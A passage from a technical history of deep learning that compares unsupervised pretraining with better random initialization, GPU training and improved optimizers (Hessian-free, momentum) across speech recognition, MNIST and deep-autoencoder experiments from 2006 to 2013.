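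Pretraining probably mattered less with 309 hours of speech because there was so much labelled data. At 100 frames per second, 309 hours contain about 111 million labelled frames, for a network of about 45 million weights. The MNIST deep belief net had 60,000 labelled images for 1.7 million weights, and the best network of 2009 on TIMIT had about a million labelled frames for nearly 14 million weights. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so these counts exaggerate how much independent evidence the speech networks had, but the difference is still large.

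A speech label also carries more information than a digit label, which supplies only 3.3 bits. A choice among 183 phone states supplies up to 7.5 bits, and a choice among 9,304 tied states up to 13.2. Larger output layers therefore weakened Hinton's argument that labels carry too little information compared with the inputs.

The Microsoft group also tested how much extra recordings helped on the voice-search task, starting from a baseline of 24 hours of speech and 69.6% sentence accuracy. Using additional speech for pretraining alone raised accuracy to 69.8%, while using the same amount with labels for fine-tuning raised it to 71.7%. Both experiments used at most 48 hours of speech, so they provide little evidence about cases with thousands of unlabelled hours and only a few labelled ones. Hinton and colleagues expected pretraining to help far more for languages with little labelled speech,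 but they reported no measurement of this in their review.

### Layer-by-layer pretraining with labels

Seide and colleagues also tried a substitute for RBMs, which they called discriminative pretraining:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer to predict the tied states by ordinary backpropagation.
2. Remove its output layer, and add a second hidden layer and a new output layer, both with random weights.
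3. Train the whole network again on the labels, including the first hidden layer.
4. Repeat until the network has the desired depth, then fine-tune it as usual.

Their first version trained the network to convergence at every stage and came close to the accuracy of RBM pretraining. Stopping each stage after a single pass through the data and using a large learning rate worked better. With seven layers, this version had a word error rate of about 16.8%, 0.3 points lower than with RBM pretraining. The gain was small, but the method also let engineers write and improve one training algorithm instead of two.

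On MNIST, pretraining with labels had done clearly worse than pretraining without them. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Bengio and colleagues froze each layer after training it, whereas Seide and colleagues kept adjusting the lower layers and stopped early, which kept those layers from settling on features that suited only a shallow network. Seide and colleagues also had far more labels. Because their experiment changed all of these at once, it does not show which mattered most, but it does show that on a large labelled task, the benefit of building a network up in stages did not depend on unsupervised learning.

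### Depth, larger targets and more data

Hybrid networks changed in several ways between the 1990s and 2011, and the Microsoft experiments allow a comparison of the effects of these changes. The Bing figures are for sentence errors and the Switchboard figures are for word errors, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Task | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied triphone states instead of phone states | Bing | 37.3% | 30.1% |
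| 11 frames of input instead of one | Switchboard, one layer | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| Seven layers instead of one, same number of weights | Switchboard | 22.4% | 17.1% |
| More labelled speech | Bing | 30.4% | 28.3% |
| More speech for pretraining only | Bing | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| RBM pretraining instead of a random start | Switchboard, seven layers | 17.4% | 17.1% |

The networks in the depth comparison were all pretrained, but pretraining hardly affected a single-layer network and improved a seven-layer network by only 0.3 points, so about 5 points of the gain from depth would have remained without it. Width could not replace depth either. Seide and colleagues reported that a single layer of 16,000 units still had an error of 22.1%.

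They also found that deeper networks benefited less from correcting for differences between speakers. Speakers with longer vocal tracts have lower resonances, and recognizers of the time corrected for this by stretching or squeezing the frequency scale for each speaker. The correction removed 9% of errors with Gaussian mixtures and 7% with a network of one hidden layer, but only 2% with a network of seven. The extra layers had apparently learned most of the correction from the labelled recordings.

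Hinton and colleagues wrote in their review that, in retrospect, most of the gain came from neighbouring frames and tied triphone states. They still credited pretraining with reducing overfitting and shortening fine-tuning, but noted that well-chosen random weights could save as much time with less effort. In *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012) attributed the networks' success on TIMIT to pretraining, depth and fine-tuning. For a data set of that size, this is consistent with the one-point gain reported in the review.

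### Into products

Soon after the Switchboard results appeared in 2011, many companies began building deep networks into their commercial recognizers. Because the networks fit into the existing search, the main obstacle was speed. According to *Summary and Future Directions*, a simple implementation took 3.89 seconds on one processor core to process each second of speech. By the end of 2011, Vincent Vanhoucke and colleagues at Google had cut this to 0.21 seconds, partly by storing the weights at lower precision.

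Google's speech recognizers kept RBM pretraining at first. In *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) pretrained each layer with a single pass through the data for both the voice-search and the YouTube recognizers. They did not report a run without pretraining, and they had little reason to try one because pretraining was much faster than fine-tuning. One fine-tuning pass through all the voice-search recordings took about 321 hours, or 13 days. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) recalled that recognizers based on stacked RBMs went into production at Google in 2012 and significantly improved speech recognition on Android phones.

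People had transcribed few of Google's training recordings, so Jaitly and colleagues used transcripts from Google's existing recognizer and kept those with high confidence scores. Because Google could label thousands of hours of speech this way, it was not short of labelled data. Pretraining helped most when labelled data was scarce.

In his lecture Hinton said that researchers then found other ways to set the starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines, but he did not date the change at Google. Judging by the published evidence, opinion changed between late 2011 and 2013. Seide and colleagues had shown that pretraining improved a deep Switchboard network's results by 0.3 points and that a method that used labels could do better. A year later, the four groups wrote that training from random weights worked much better than people had thought, given plenty of labels, carefully scaled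 starting weights and suitable batch sizes. They still maintained that pretraining improved test results, sometimes significantly.

Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury went further in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (2013), calling generative pretraining unnecessary when there is a very large amount of labelled data. They wrote that its main effect in that case is to give the starting weights about the right scale, which can be done in simpler ways. They admitted that the original recipe had rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses" because training was too slow to test each part.

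The Montreal group's resampling test on MNIST had counted against the scale explanation, but the two findings can both be right. That test used networks with one or two layers and a small training set, so pretraining helped mostly by reducing overfitting. A seven-layer speech network trained on 111 million labelled frames was much less likely to overfit, and the remaining problem was getting a useful error signal to the lowest layers. Deng and colleagues did not isolate the effect of scale in a speech network experimentally, so their explanation rests on the small gaps that others had measured and on the success of carefully scaled random weights.

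## Plain networks trained on graphics cards, 2010

A year before the Switchboard experiments of 2011, four researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, trained deep networks successfully without pretraining. They wanted to know whether deep fully connected networks really failed or only needed more training than anyone had been able to give them. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reported a test error of 0.35% on MNIST from such networks, trained by ordinary backpropagation from random weights. Pretraining had first become known for its results on the same dataset.

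### Five networks

Cireşan and colleagues trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers. The most accurate had five, of 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 units. They enlarged each digit to 29 by 29 pixels, so the network had 841 inputs, and the number of weights was

$$841 \times 2{,}500 + 2{,}500 \times 2{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times 1{,}500 + 1{,}500 \times 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times 500 + 500 \times 10 = 12{,}107{,}500.$$

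That is about seven times as many as in the deep belief net of 2006.

The training method was simple. The program adjusted the weights after every image instead of after a batch, and the learning rate shrank by a constant factor after each epoch, from 0.001 to 0.000001. Training a network took more than $10^{15}$ updates of individual weights. The largest network had 12.1 million weights and trained on 60,000 images per epoch, which gives about $7.3 \times 10^{11}$ updates per epoch and roughly 1,400 epochs in total. Its learning rate therefore fell by about 0.5% per epoch.

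### New images in every epoch

A network with 12 million weights can easily memorize 60,000 images. To prevent this, the program combined two kinds of distortion to make a new version of the whole training set at the start of every epoch, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

Affine distortions rotate, slant and stretch the whole digit. The program picked a random angle of up to 15 degrees for the rotation or slant, and stretched or shrank the height and width separately by up to 15% or 20%. For the digits 1 and 7 it limited the angle to 7.5 degrees, because a tilted 1 can look like a 7.

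Elastic distortions bend different parts of the digit in different directions, to imitate the small involuntary movements of a writer's hand. Simard and colleagues had introduced them in 2003. The method has three steps:

1. Give every pixel a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement between −1 and 1.
2. Smooth the displacements by averaging each one with its neighbours, using a bell-shaped weighting with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels. Neighbouring pixels then move in similar directions.
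3. Multiply all the displacements by a constant $\alpha$, because the averaging has made them very small.

A $\sigma$ close to zero breaks the image up into noise, and a very large one shifts the whole digit. Cireşan and colleagues used values of 5 to 6 for $\sigma$ and 36 to 38 for $\alpha$, which moves a typical pixel by about one pixel width.

A displaced pixel usually lands between four pixels of the original image, so the program interpolates its grey level from theirs. In an example from Simard and colleagues, a pixel takes its new value from a point 1.75 pixels to the right and half a pixel down. The two nearest pixels in the upper row have grey levels of 3 and 7, and the two in the lower row have 5 and 9. Three quarters of the way along, the upper row gives 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 and the lower row gives 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. The point is halfway between the rows, so the new grey level is 7.

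Because the networks trained only on distorted images, Cireşan and colleagues could use all 60,000 originals as a validation set. They then tested the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error.

### What the graphics card made possible

Training on one image at a time is hard to spread over several computers, because each update depends on the previous one and the machines would spend most of their time exchanging weights. The arithmetic for a single image is much easier to divide, because it consists mainly of multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices, which breaks down into thousands of small calculations that can run at the same time. Graphics cards are built for this kind of work, and the GTX 280 that the Swiss group used has 240 simple processors. Programmers once had to write their calculations as drawing operations to run them on such cards, but in 2007 the card's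 maker, Nvidia, began offering a general programming language for them.

The card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Training the largest network still took 114.5 hours, almost five days, but would have taken more than six months on the processor. The distortions also had to move to the card, because distorting the training set took the processor 93 seconds per epoch, including 87 for the elastic part. The card made this step ten times faster.

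Networks of all these sizes got below 1% test error within 20 to 30 epochs, which took less than two hours. The rest of the training removed a few dozen more errors.

Graphics cards sped up pretraining as well as training from random starting weights. A year earlier, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, had used the same model of card to train RBMs by contrastive divergence, which, like backpropagation, spends most of its time multiplying by weight matrices. Compared with a dual-core processor, the card was 13 times faster for an RBM with 576 visible and 1,024 hidden units, and 73 times faster for one with 4,096 visible and 11,008 hidden units. For the larger RBM, which has 45 million weights, the time to process a million examples fell from almost 35 hours to 29 minutes. Raina and colleagues estimated that a deep belief net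 with four layers and 100 million weights would take about a day to train instead of several weeks. They measured only speed, so their results do not show whether such a large network would have been more accurate.

Faster hardware helped both methods, but it mattered more to the argument about whether deep networks could be trained from random weights. Pretraining had already been practical on ordinary processors, but nobody had been able to train a large deep network from random weights for a thousand epochs. Large networks still needed graphics cards, and the Toronto group trained its 2012 image classifier on two of them.

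### Error by depth and size

The table gives the Swiss results. The last column is the lowest test error at any epoch, which is too optimistic because it uses the test set to choose when to stop.

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% | 0.44% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% | 0.40% |
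| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% | 0.43% |

Test error fell steadily over the first four networks, but each was both deeper and wider than the last, so the table does not separate the effect of depth from that of size. Depth alone seems not to have been enough, since the nine-layer network had more weights than the network with four hidden layers yet made three more errors. The best and worst networks differ by only 14 test images, about 1.5 standard errors, and Cireşan and colleagues trained only one network of each kind, so some of the ordering may be luck.

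The nine-layer network is still the most telling result in the table because it clearly shows that deep, fully connected networks can be trained from random weights. In the Montreal experiments, networks with only five hidden layers had hardly trained at all from such a start. The Swiss network had nine fully connected layers, with no pretraining and no shared weights to ease the learning, and it misread 44 of 10,000 digits.

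### Why the gradients survived

Cireşan and colleagues credited their success to big networks, many distorted images and fast hardware. Two less conspicuous choices probably also mattered. Their units computed a scaled tanh,

$$f(s) = 1.7159\,\tanh(0.6666\,s),$$

which has a slope of 1.14 at $s = 0$, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid units in the Montreal networks. They also drew the starting weights from the range ±0.05 in every layer. For a unit with 2,500 incoming connections, the Montreal rule would have given ±0.02.

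A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. When an error signal passes down from a layer of $n$ units through random weights with standard deviation $d$, its typical size changes by a factor of

$$f'(s)\,\sqrt{n}\,d.$$

Weights drawn uniformly from ±0.05 have a standard deviation of 0.029. In the largest Swiss network, the signal passes back from the fifth hidden layer to the first through layers of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 units. If a typical slope is 0.8, which allows for units that are not at the steepest point of their curve, these four steps multiply the signal by 0.52, 0.73, 0.89 and 1.03. Together they reduce it to 0.35, or about a third, of its original size.

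For a Montreal network with layers of equal width, the standard deviation of the weights is $1/\sqrt{3n}$. Even at the sigmoid's steepest point, the factor is

$$\tfrac14 \times \sqrt{n} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{3n}} = 0.144,$$

and after four layers the signal has shrunk to about 1/2,300 of its size. The Swiss networks thus started without much of a vanishing gradient problem. Cireşan and colleagues did not try other units or starting ranges, so their experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from patience and how much from a better starting point.

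### Comparing 0.35% with the pretrained networks

Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, compared the Swiss network's 0.35% error with a pretrained network's 1.2% and called it "three times better". He mentioned that his group had used distorted images, but only the 1.2% result belongs to the permutation-invariant task. The Swiss network did not use the layout of the pixels, but a program must know which pixels are neighbours to bend or rotate a digit, so the distorted images added knowledge of geometry to the training set.

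The group's later work shows how much this knowledge helped. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, trained seven networks, each with one hidden layer of 800 units, on the original MNIST images and seven more on distorted ones. The average error was 1.80% without distortions and 0.69% with them. The big five-layer network had an error of 0.35%. On the 10,000 test images, the drop from 1.80% to 0.35% is 145 fewer errors, of which the distortions account for about 111 and the larger, deeper network for about 34.

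The 1.80% error rate is almost identical to the 1.81% that Erhan and colleagues had measured for networks with one hidden layer and no pretraining. Without distortions, the Swiss method therefore did no better than the Montreal baseline and much worse than the pretrained networks. The 2011 report also says that distortions were essential to keep the networks with up to 12 million weights from overfitting, but it gives no error rate for a deep network without them.

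The proper comparison is with other methods that used distorted digits. The figures for the pretrained convolutional network are those of Ranzato and colleagues.

| Network | Knowledge of the layout | Pretraining | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief net, 2006 | None | All layers | 1.25% |
| One hidden layer, 2011 | None | None | 1.80% |
| One hidden layer, 2011 | Distortions | None | 0.69% |
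| Five hidden layers, 2010 | Distortions | None | 0.35% |
| Convolutional, 2003 | Distortions, convolution | None | 0.40% |
| Convolutional, 2006 | Distortions, convolution | None | 0.49% |
| Convolutional, 2006 | Distortions, convolution | First layer | 0.39% |

The improvement over the convolutional networks' error rates of 0.39% and 0.40% was not statistically significant, although Cireşan and colleagues described their result as significantly better. Their network made five fewer errors on the test images than the 2003 network, a difference of about 0.6 standard errors. Even if all 35 of its errors had been among the 40 that the older network made, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. The fair conclusion is that a plain deep network with enough training matched the best specialized ones. That was still surprising, since Simard and colleagues had concluded in 2003 that a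 fully connected network could not easily learn from distorted images what a convolutional network has built in.

### Did pretraining become unnecessary?

Schmidhuber said in SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021) that the 2010 work showed unsupervised pretraining was not necessary for deep networks, and that a reviewer had called the work a "wake-up call to the machine learning community". The first claim is right for MNIST with distorted images, but the experiment did not include a pretrained version of the same networks, so it cannot show whether pretraining would have helped them further.

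Erhan and colleagues had made that comparison on their 10 million distorted digits and found that pretraining still helped, while extra layers without it did not. In the Swiss results, extra layers came with lower error. The largest Swiss network was trained on more than 80 million distorted images, at least eight times as many, and it had tanh units, a wider range of starting weights and a falling learning rate instead of a constant one. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, and neither group varied them one at a time.

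Distorting the training images did a similar job to adding unlabelled data. A pretrained network learns from the images themselves how digits vary. With distortion, the programmer specifies some of this variation in advance, and each new image comes with a correct label. However, the programmer has to know which changes leave the label correct.

Distortions that help with digits do not always help with other images. In 2011 the same group trained convolutional networks from random weights on graphics cards and set new records of 2.53% error on NORB (stereo photographs of solid objects) and 19.51% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* that rotating, stretching and bending the NORB photographs seemed to make the networks generalize worse. Small shifts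 helped on both sets. On CIFAR-10, shifting the training images by up to 5% cut one network's error from 28.87% to 20.26%.

The previous best error rate on CIFAR-10 was 20.40%, from a method that learned its features without labels. Cireşan and colleagues improved on it by 0.89 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, so supervised training had caught up with unsupervised feature learning on this task but had not clearly overtaken it. They wrote that their networks needed no unsupervised pretraining if they had "a labeled dataset of sufficient size". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 labelled training images per class.

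## Better initialization and optimizers on deep autoencoders, 2006 to 2013

Deep autoencoders were a harder test of optimization than the Swiss digit classifiers. Even a badly trained classifier can usually fit the MNIST training images, but deep autoencoders could not fit their training data from the usual random weights. In 2006 pretraining seemed indispensable for them. By 2013 researchers had trained the same autoencoders from random weights to lower training errors, by choosing those weights better and using better optimizers.

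### The 2006 autoencoders

A deep autoencoder is a network whose layers narrow to a small code and then widen again to rebuild the input. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) trained three of them on small greyscale images in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*.

The hardest autoencoder to train was the one for pictures of curves. A program drew each curve through three random points, so the points' six coordinates determined all 784 pixels. The encoder had layers of 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units, and the decoder had the same layers in reverse, for a total of 11 hidden layers and 840,000 weights. The six code units were linear and the rest were sigmoid. The encoder for MNIST digits had layers of 1,000, 500, 250 and 30 units, and the one for 625-pixel patches of faces had layers of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 30.

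Hinton and Salakhutdinov trained one RBM for each encoder layer, in most cases for 50 passes through the data. They then "unrolled" the stack by using each RBM's weights in the encoder and again, in the reverse direction, in the decoder. Finally, they fine-tuned all the layers with backpropagation to reduce the reconstruction error.

Without pretraining, the curves network produced the average training image for every input, even after 500 epochs of training. A shallower autoencoder with a single layer of 532 units before the code and almost the same number of weights did learn from a random start, though more slowly than with pretraining. The deeper network therefore failed because of its depth rather than its number of weights.

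The pretrained networks had lower errors than principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method for compressing data. On test images of curves, the network's average squared error per image was 1.44 with a code of six numbers, while PCA's was 5.90 even with 18. With codes of 30 numbers, the errors were 3.00 for the network and 13.87 for PCA on digits, and 126 and 135 on faces.

Hinton and Salakhutdinov tried other learning rates, weight penalties and lengths of RBM training, and saw no significant difference after fine-tuning. They concluded that the precise pretrained weights did not matter as long as they lay in a good region. This suggested that some other procedure might also find such a region and replace pretraining.

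### How gradients change from layer to layer

Glorot and Bengio worked out in 2010 how large random starting weights should be. They assumed that the weights are independent with mean zero, and that the inputs to the tanh units are small, so that tanh is almost a straight line of slope 1. They considered a layer of weights with $k$ units below it and $m$ above it.

1. On the way up, each unit adds $k$ terms, one for each unit below. The variances of independent terms add, so the signal's variance changes by a factor of $k\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$.
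2. On the way down, the same reasoning with the $m$ units above gives a factor of $m\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$ for the variance of the error signal.
3. Keeping both variances constant would require $\mathrm{Var}(W)$ to equal $1/k$ and also $1/m$. Unless the layers have equal width, no value does both, so Glorot and Bengio chose the compromise

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = \frac{2}{k+m}.$$

4. Numbers spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$ have a variance of $a^2/3$. Setting this equal to the compromise gives the range

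$$\left[-\frac{\sqrt6}{\sqrt{k+m}},\; \frac{\sqrt6}{\sqrt{k+m}}\right].$$

The common range at the time, which the Montreal experiments had used, was $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$. Its variance is $1/(3k)$. If all layers have the same width, the variance of the error signal falls to a third at every tanh layer. Sigmoid units also multiply it by the square of their slope, at most 1/16, so it falls to

$$\frac{1}{16}\times\frac13 = \frac{1}{48}.$$

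For layers of 1,000 units, the old range is ±0.032 and the new one is ±0.055. The new weights are 1.7 times as large, but the difference compounds with depth. The table shows the typical size of the error signal (the square root of its variance) relative to its size at the top.

| Units and starting range | Variance factor per layer | Size after 4 layers | Size after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
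| Sigmoid, old range | 1/48 | 1/2,304 | 1/255,000,000 |
| Tanh, old range | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/243 |
| Tanh, new range | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Autoencoders have layers of unequal width, so the compromise never fits them exactly. In the digits autoencoder, the weights between the layers of 500 and 250 units would have a range of ±0.089. In the encoder, these weights multiply the variance of the activations by 4/3 in the forward pass and the variance of the gradients by 2/3 in the backward pass. The matching decoder layer does the opposite, so the errors nearly cancel over the whole network.

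The shrinking error signal only partly explains why tanh networks trained badly with the old range, because a weight's gradient also depends on the activity below it. In a tanh network the error signal shrinks on the way down and the activity shrinks on the way up, so their product starts out about the same size in every layer. This surprised Glorot and Bengio until their equations explained it. During training the gradient sizes came to differ between layers, more so with the old range. This may have slowed learning, because one learning rate then had to suit very different layers. In sigmoid networks, units start with outputs near 0.5 in every layer, so the activity does not shrink on the way up to offset the shrinking error signal, and the gradients of the lowest weights vanish.

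### Test errors with the old and new ranges

Glorot and Bengio trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units and chose the learning rate separately for each type of network. Besides sigmoid and tanh units, they tried the softsign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which resembles tanh but flattens more gradually. The table gives test errors. This ImageNet task is small, with greyscale images of 37 by 37 pixels in ten classes.

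| Units | Starting range | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Old | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh | Old | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.58% |
| Tanh | New | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
| Softsign | Old | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |
| Softsign | New | 16.06% | 1.72% | 53.8% | 68.13% |

Because the shapes task has an endless supply of training images, differences in error reflect differences in optimization, as with the ten million digits. On this task, the new range for the initial weights cut the tanh network's errors by more than two fifths. Softsign units with the old range did almost as well as tanh units with the new one, so changing the initial weights was not the only way to reduce the error. With the old range, the tanh layers saturated one after another from the bottom up, which Glorot and Bengio could not explain.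 The softsign layers saturated less, and they did so together.

The gains were smaller on the other tasks. On MNIST, the tanh network misclassified 12 fewer test images, a difference well within chance variation. On CIFAR-10 and the small ImageNet task, with 10,000 test images each, the improvements were about 4 and 3 standard errors.

Glorot and Bengio also plotted the error of a network pretrained with denoising autoencoders on the shapes task, but they published only the curve, without a final figure. They concluded that keeping activity and gradients at a steady size removes "a good part of the discrepancy" between purely supervised networks and pretrained ones. On MNIST a gap clearly remained. The best error in their table, 1.64%, is 44 images worse than the 1.20% that the same group had reported for three layers with RBM pretraining. The networks differ in size and depth, but the gap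 is about 2.6 standard errors. Better starting weights can make a network easier to train, but unlike pretraining they carry no information about the images, so they could not be expected to reduce overfitting on a small training set.

### Valleys in the error surface

In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) argued that gradient descent on deep networks was moving slowly along a long, narrow valley in the loss surface, not getting stuck in the apparent local minima that Erhan and colleagues had described.

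Suppose the error is $50x^2 + \tfrac12 y^2$. Its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 100 along $x$ and 1 along $y$. With a learning rate above 0.02, gradient descent overshoots along $x$ by more at every step. Just below that limit, each step removes about 2% of the remaining distance along $y$, so covering 99% of the distance takes about 230 steps. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature there and reaches the minimum in one step.

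Martens gave the example of two hidden units that have almost identical weights and so do almost the same job. The network would work better if they differed, but making them differ lowers the error only slightly at first, so gradient descent hardly moves in that direction. The curvature in that direction is also tiny, so a method that takes curvature into account will move a long way. Vanishing gradients have a similar remedy, because the curvature shrinks along with the gradients in the lower layers.

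Newton's method itself is impractical here. The digits autoencoder has about 2.8 million weights, so its matrix of curvatures, the Hessian, has about 8 trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization, which researchers in numerical optimization had studied for decades, avoids storing the matrix:

1. The program approximates the error around the current weights $\theta$ by a quadratic function.
2. It looks for the minimum of that function by the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of the Hessian $H$ with a vector $d$. One extra gradient is enough to estimate each product:

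$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla f(\theta + \epsilon d) - \nabla f(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

3. It adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, so that the step stays where the quadratic is a fair approximation. If the error falls by less than a quarter of the predicted amount, the constant grows by half. If it falls by more than three quarters, the constant shrinks by a third.
4. It moves the weights and begins the next search from the last answer, which Martens found improved performance by a factor of about ten.

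In practice, Martens computed the products with a more accurate method and replaced the Hessian with a matrix that never has negative curvature. A run rarely took more than 200 steps, compared with tens of thousands for stochastic gradient descent, but a single step could require hundreds of products.

Martens also changed the starting weights, giving each unit only 15 nonzero incoming weights, from randomly chosen units in the layer below. In a dense layer, the weights must be very small to keep the units from saturating, which makes the units respond similarly. With fewer connections, the weights can be larger and the units' responses more varied.

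### Pretraining against the new optimizer

Martens used the same three autoencoders and data as Hinton and Salakhutdinov, and re-ran their method for many more epochs to make the comparison fair. He could not reproduce their result on faces. The table gives the average squared error per test image.

| Method | Curves | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2006 paper | 1.44 | 3.00 | 126 |
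| Pretraining, Martens's longer run | 0.82 | 2.72 | – |
| Same, with weight penalty | – | 2.61 | – |
| Hessian-free, random start | 0.20 | 2.78 | 139 |
| Same, with weight penalty | – | 2.55 | 122 |
| Hessian-free, pretrained start | 0.21 | 2.46 | – |
| Same, with weight penalty | – | 2.28 | – |

On the curves dataset, the Hessian-free method with a random start had a quarter of the error of the longer pretrained run, and adding pretraining made no difference. In 2006, the same network had learned nothing from random weights.

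On the digits, the Hessian-free method with a random start lowered the training error from 2.31 to 1.64, but the test error was slightly higher because the network overfitted. A weight penalty brought the test error down to about the level of the 2006 method with the same penalty. Combining pretraining with the Hessian-free method gave the best result, a test error of 2.28, about 11% lower than the Hessian-free method without pretraining.

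Without the penalty, the training error on digits was 1.64 from random weights and 1.63 from pretrained ones. Pretraining therefore no longer helped optimization, apart from speeding it up, but it still had a regularizing effect. This fits the Montreal group's conclusion that pretraining mainly regularizes classifiers. It also explains why autoencoders had looked like an exception. With weak optimizers, pretraining had to help with both optimization and regularization, and optimization was a much bigger problem for an autoencoder with 11 hidden layers.

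### Starting weights and momentum

Martens had changed the optimizer and the starting weights together, so his results did not show which mattered more. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) trained the same autoencoders from the sparse starting weights using stochastic gradient descent, with and without momentum.

Momentum is a much simpler way to move along a valley. The program keeps a running velocity $v$ and adds it to the weights at each step:

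$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t - \varepsilon\nabla f(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_{t+1}.$$

Momentum builds up speed from gradients that keep pointing the same way and cancels out those that alternate in sign. With $\mu = 0.999$, a constant gradient eventually moves the weights 1,000 times as far per step as it would without momentum. Boris Polyak showed in 1964 that near a minimum, momentum can cut the number of steps by a factor of $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the valley above, $R$ is 100, so momentum would need about 23 steps instead of 230.

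Sutskever and colleagues also tried a variant by Yurii Nesterov that computes the gradient at $\theta_t + \mu v_t$, where the velocity is about to carry the weights. If the velocity is carrying them in a bad direction, the gradient corrects it one step earlier, which makes large values of $\mu$ safer.

They raised $\mu$ gradually, from 0.5 at the start to 0.9 after 1,000 updates and 0.99 after about 12,000, up to a maximum that they varied between runs. Each run had 750,000 updates on batches of 200 images, or about 2,500 passes through the digits. For the last 1,000 updates they lowered $\mu$ to 0.9 so that the weights could settle, which cut the error on digits from 1.20 to 0.73. Lowering it earlier made the final result worse, even when progress seemed to have stopped. They suspected that the weights were still moving along the valley floor, but that bouncing between its walls kept the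 error from falling.

The next table gives training errors, the only kind reported for these results, which are not comparable with the test errors above. Olivier Chapelle and Dumitru Erhan obtained their 2011 result with tanh units, Glorot and Bengio's starting weights and no pretraining.

| Method | Curves | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, Martens's longer run | 0.74 | 2.31 | – |
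| Gradient descent, sparse start | 0.48 | 2.1 | 36.4 |
| Gradient descent, Chapelle and Erhan | 0.16 | 0.9 | – |
| Classical momentum, sparse start | 0.10 | 0.77 | 8.3 |
| Nesterov's momentum, sparse start | 0.074 | 0.73 | 7.7 |
| Hessian-free, Martens (2010) | 0.11 | 1.40 | 12.9 |
| Hessian-free, improved version (2013) | 0.058 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

The second row matters most for whether pretraining was necessary. Plain gradient descent without momentum, starting from well-chosen random weights, fitted the curves dataset better than the pretrained network did. The comparison on digits is looser because Martens had stopped the pretrained run early to avoid overfitting. On curves, classical momentum cut the error by a further factor of almost five and Nesterov momentum by a factor of more than six, to about the level of the Hessian-free method.

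Sutskever and colleagues also multiplied all the sparse starting weights by different constants. On curves, the training error was 0.074 with the standard weights, 0.083 with weights twice as large and 0.35 with weights four times as large. With weights half or a quarter as large, it was 16. The network probably learned nothing in those two runs and output the average image, as the 2006 network had.

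The variance calculation suggests that the smaller weights failed because they shrank the error signal too much. The sparse weights have a variance of 1, and in layers of equal width each unit has on average 15 connections to the layer above. At the steepest point of the sigmoid, each layer multiplies the variance of the error signal by $15/16$, which is close to the ideal value of 1. Halving the weights reduces this factor to $15/64$. After ten layers, the signal keeps 72% of its size with the standard weights and 0.07% with the halved ones. Both figures are smaller when units are away from the steepest point, but the contrast remains. Martens found his scheme by trial and error, and it nearly satisfies the rule that Glorot and Bengio derived for tanh units in the same year.

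Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights, such as Hinton and Salakhutdinov's, had probably failed because of poor starting weights. The evidence supports this for training error. They also argued that better optimization on these tasks improves results on test images, because undertrained networks do badly on those too. That is clearly true of the curves dataset, but Martens's results on digits show that training error can fall a lot with no improvement on the test set.

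Researchers have continued to test optimizers on these autoencoders since pretraining fell out of use. Emirahmetoglu and Stewart (2025), in *Training Autoencoders Using Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization with LSMR*, trained on the curves and MNIST images and found that Martens's sparse initialization worked best of those they tried.

### Why depth need not slow learning

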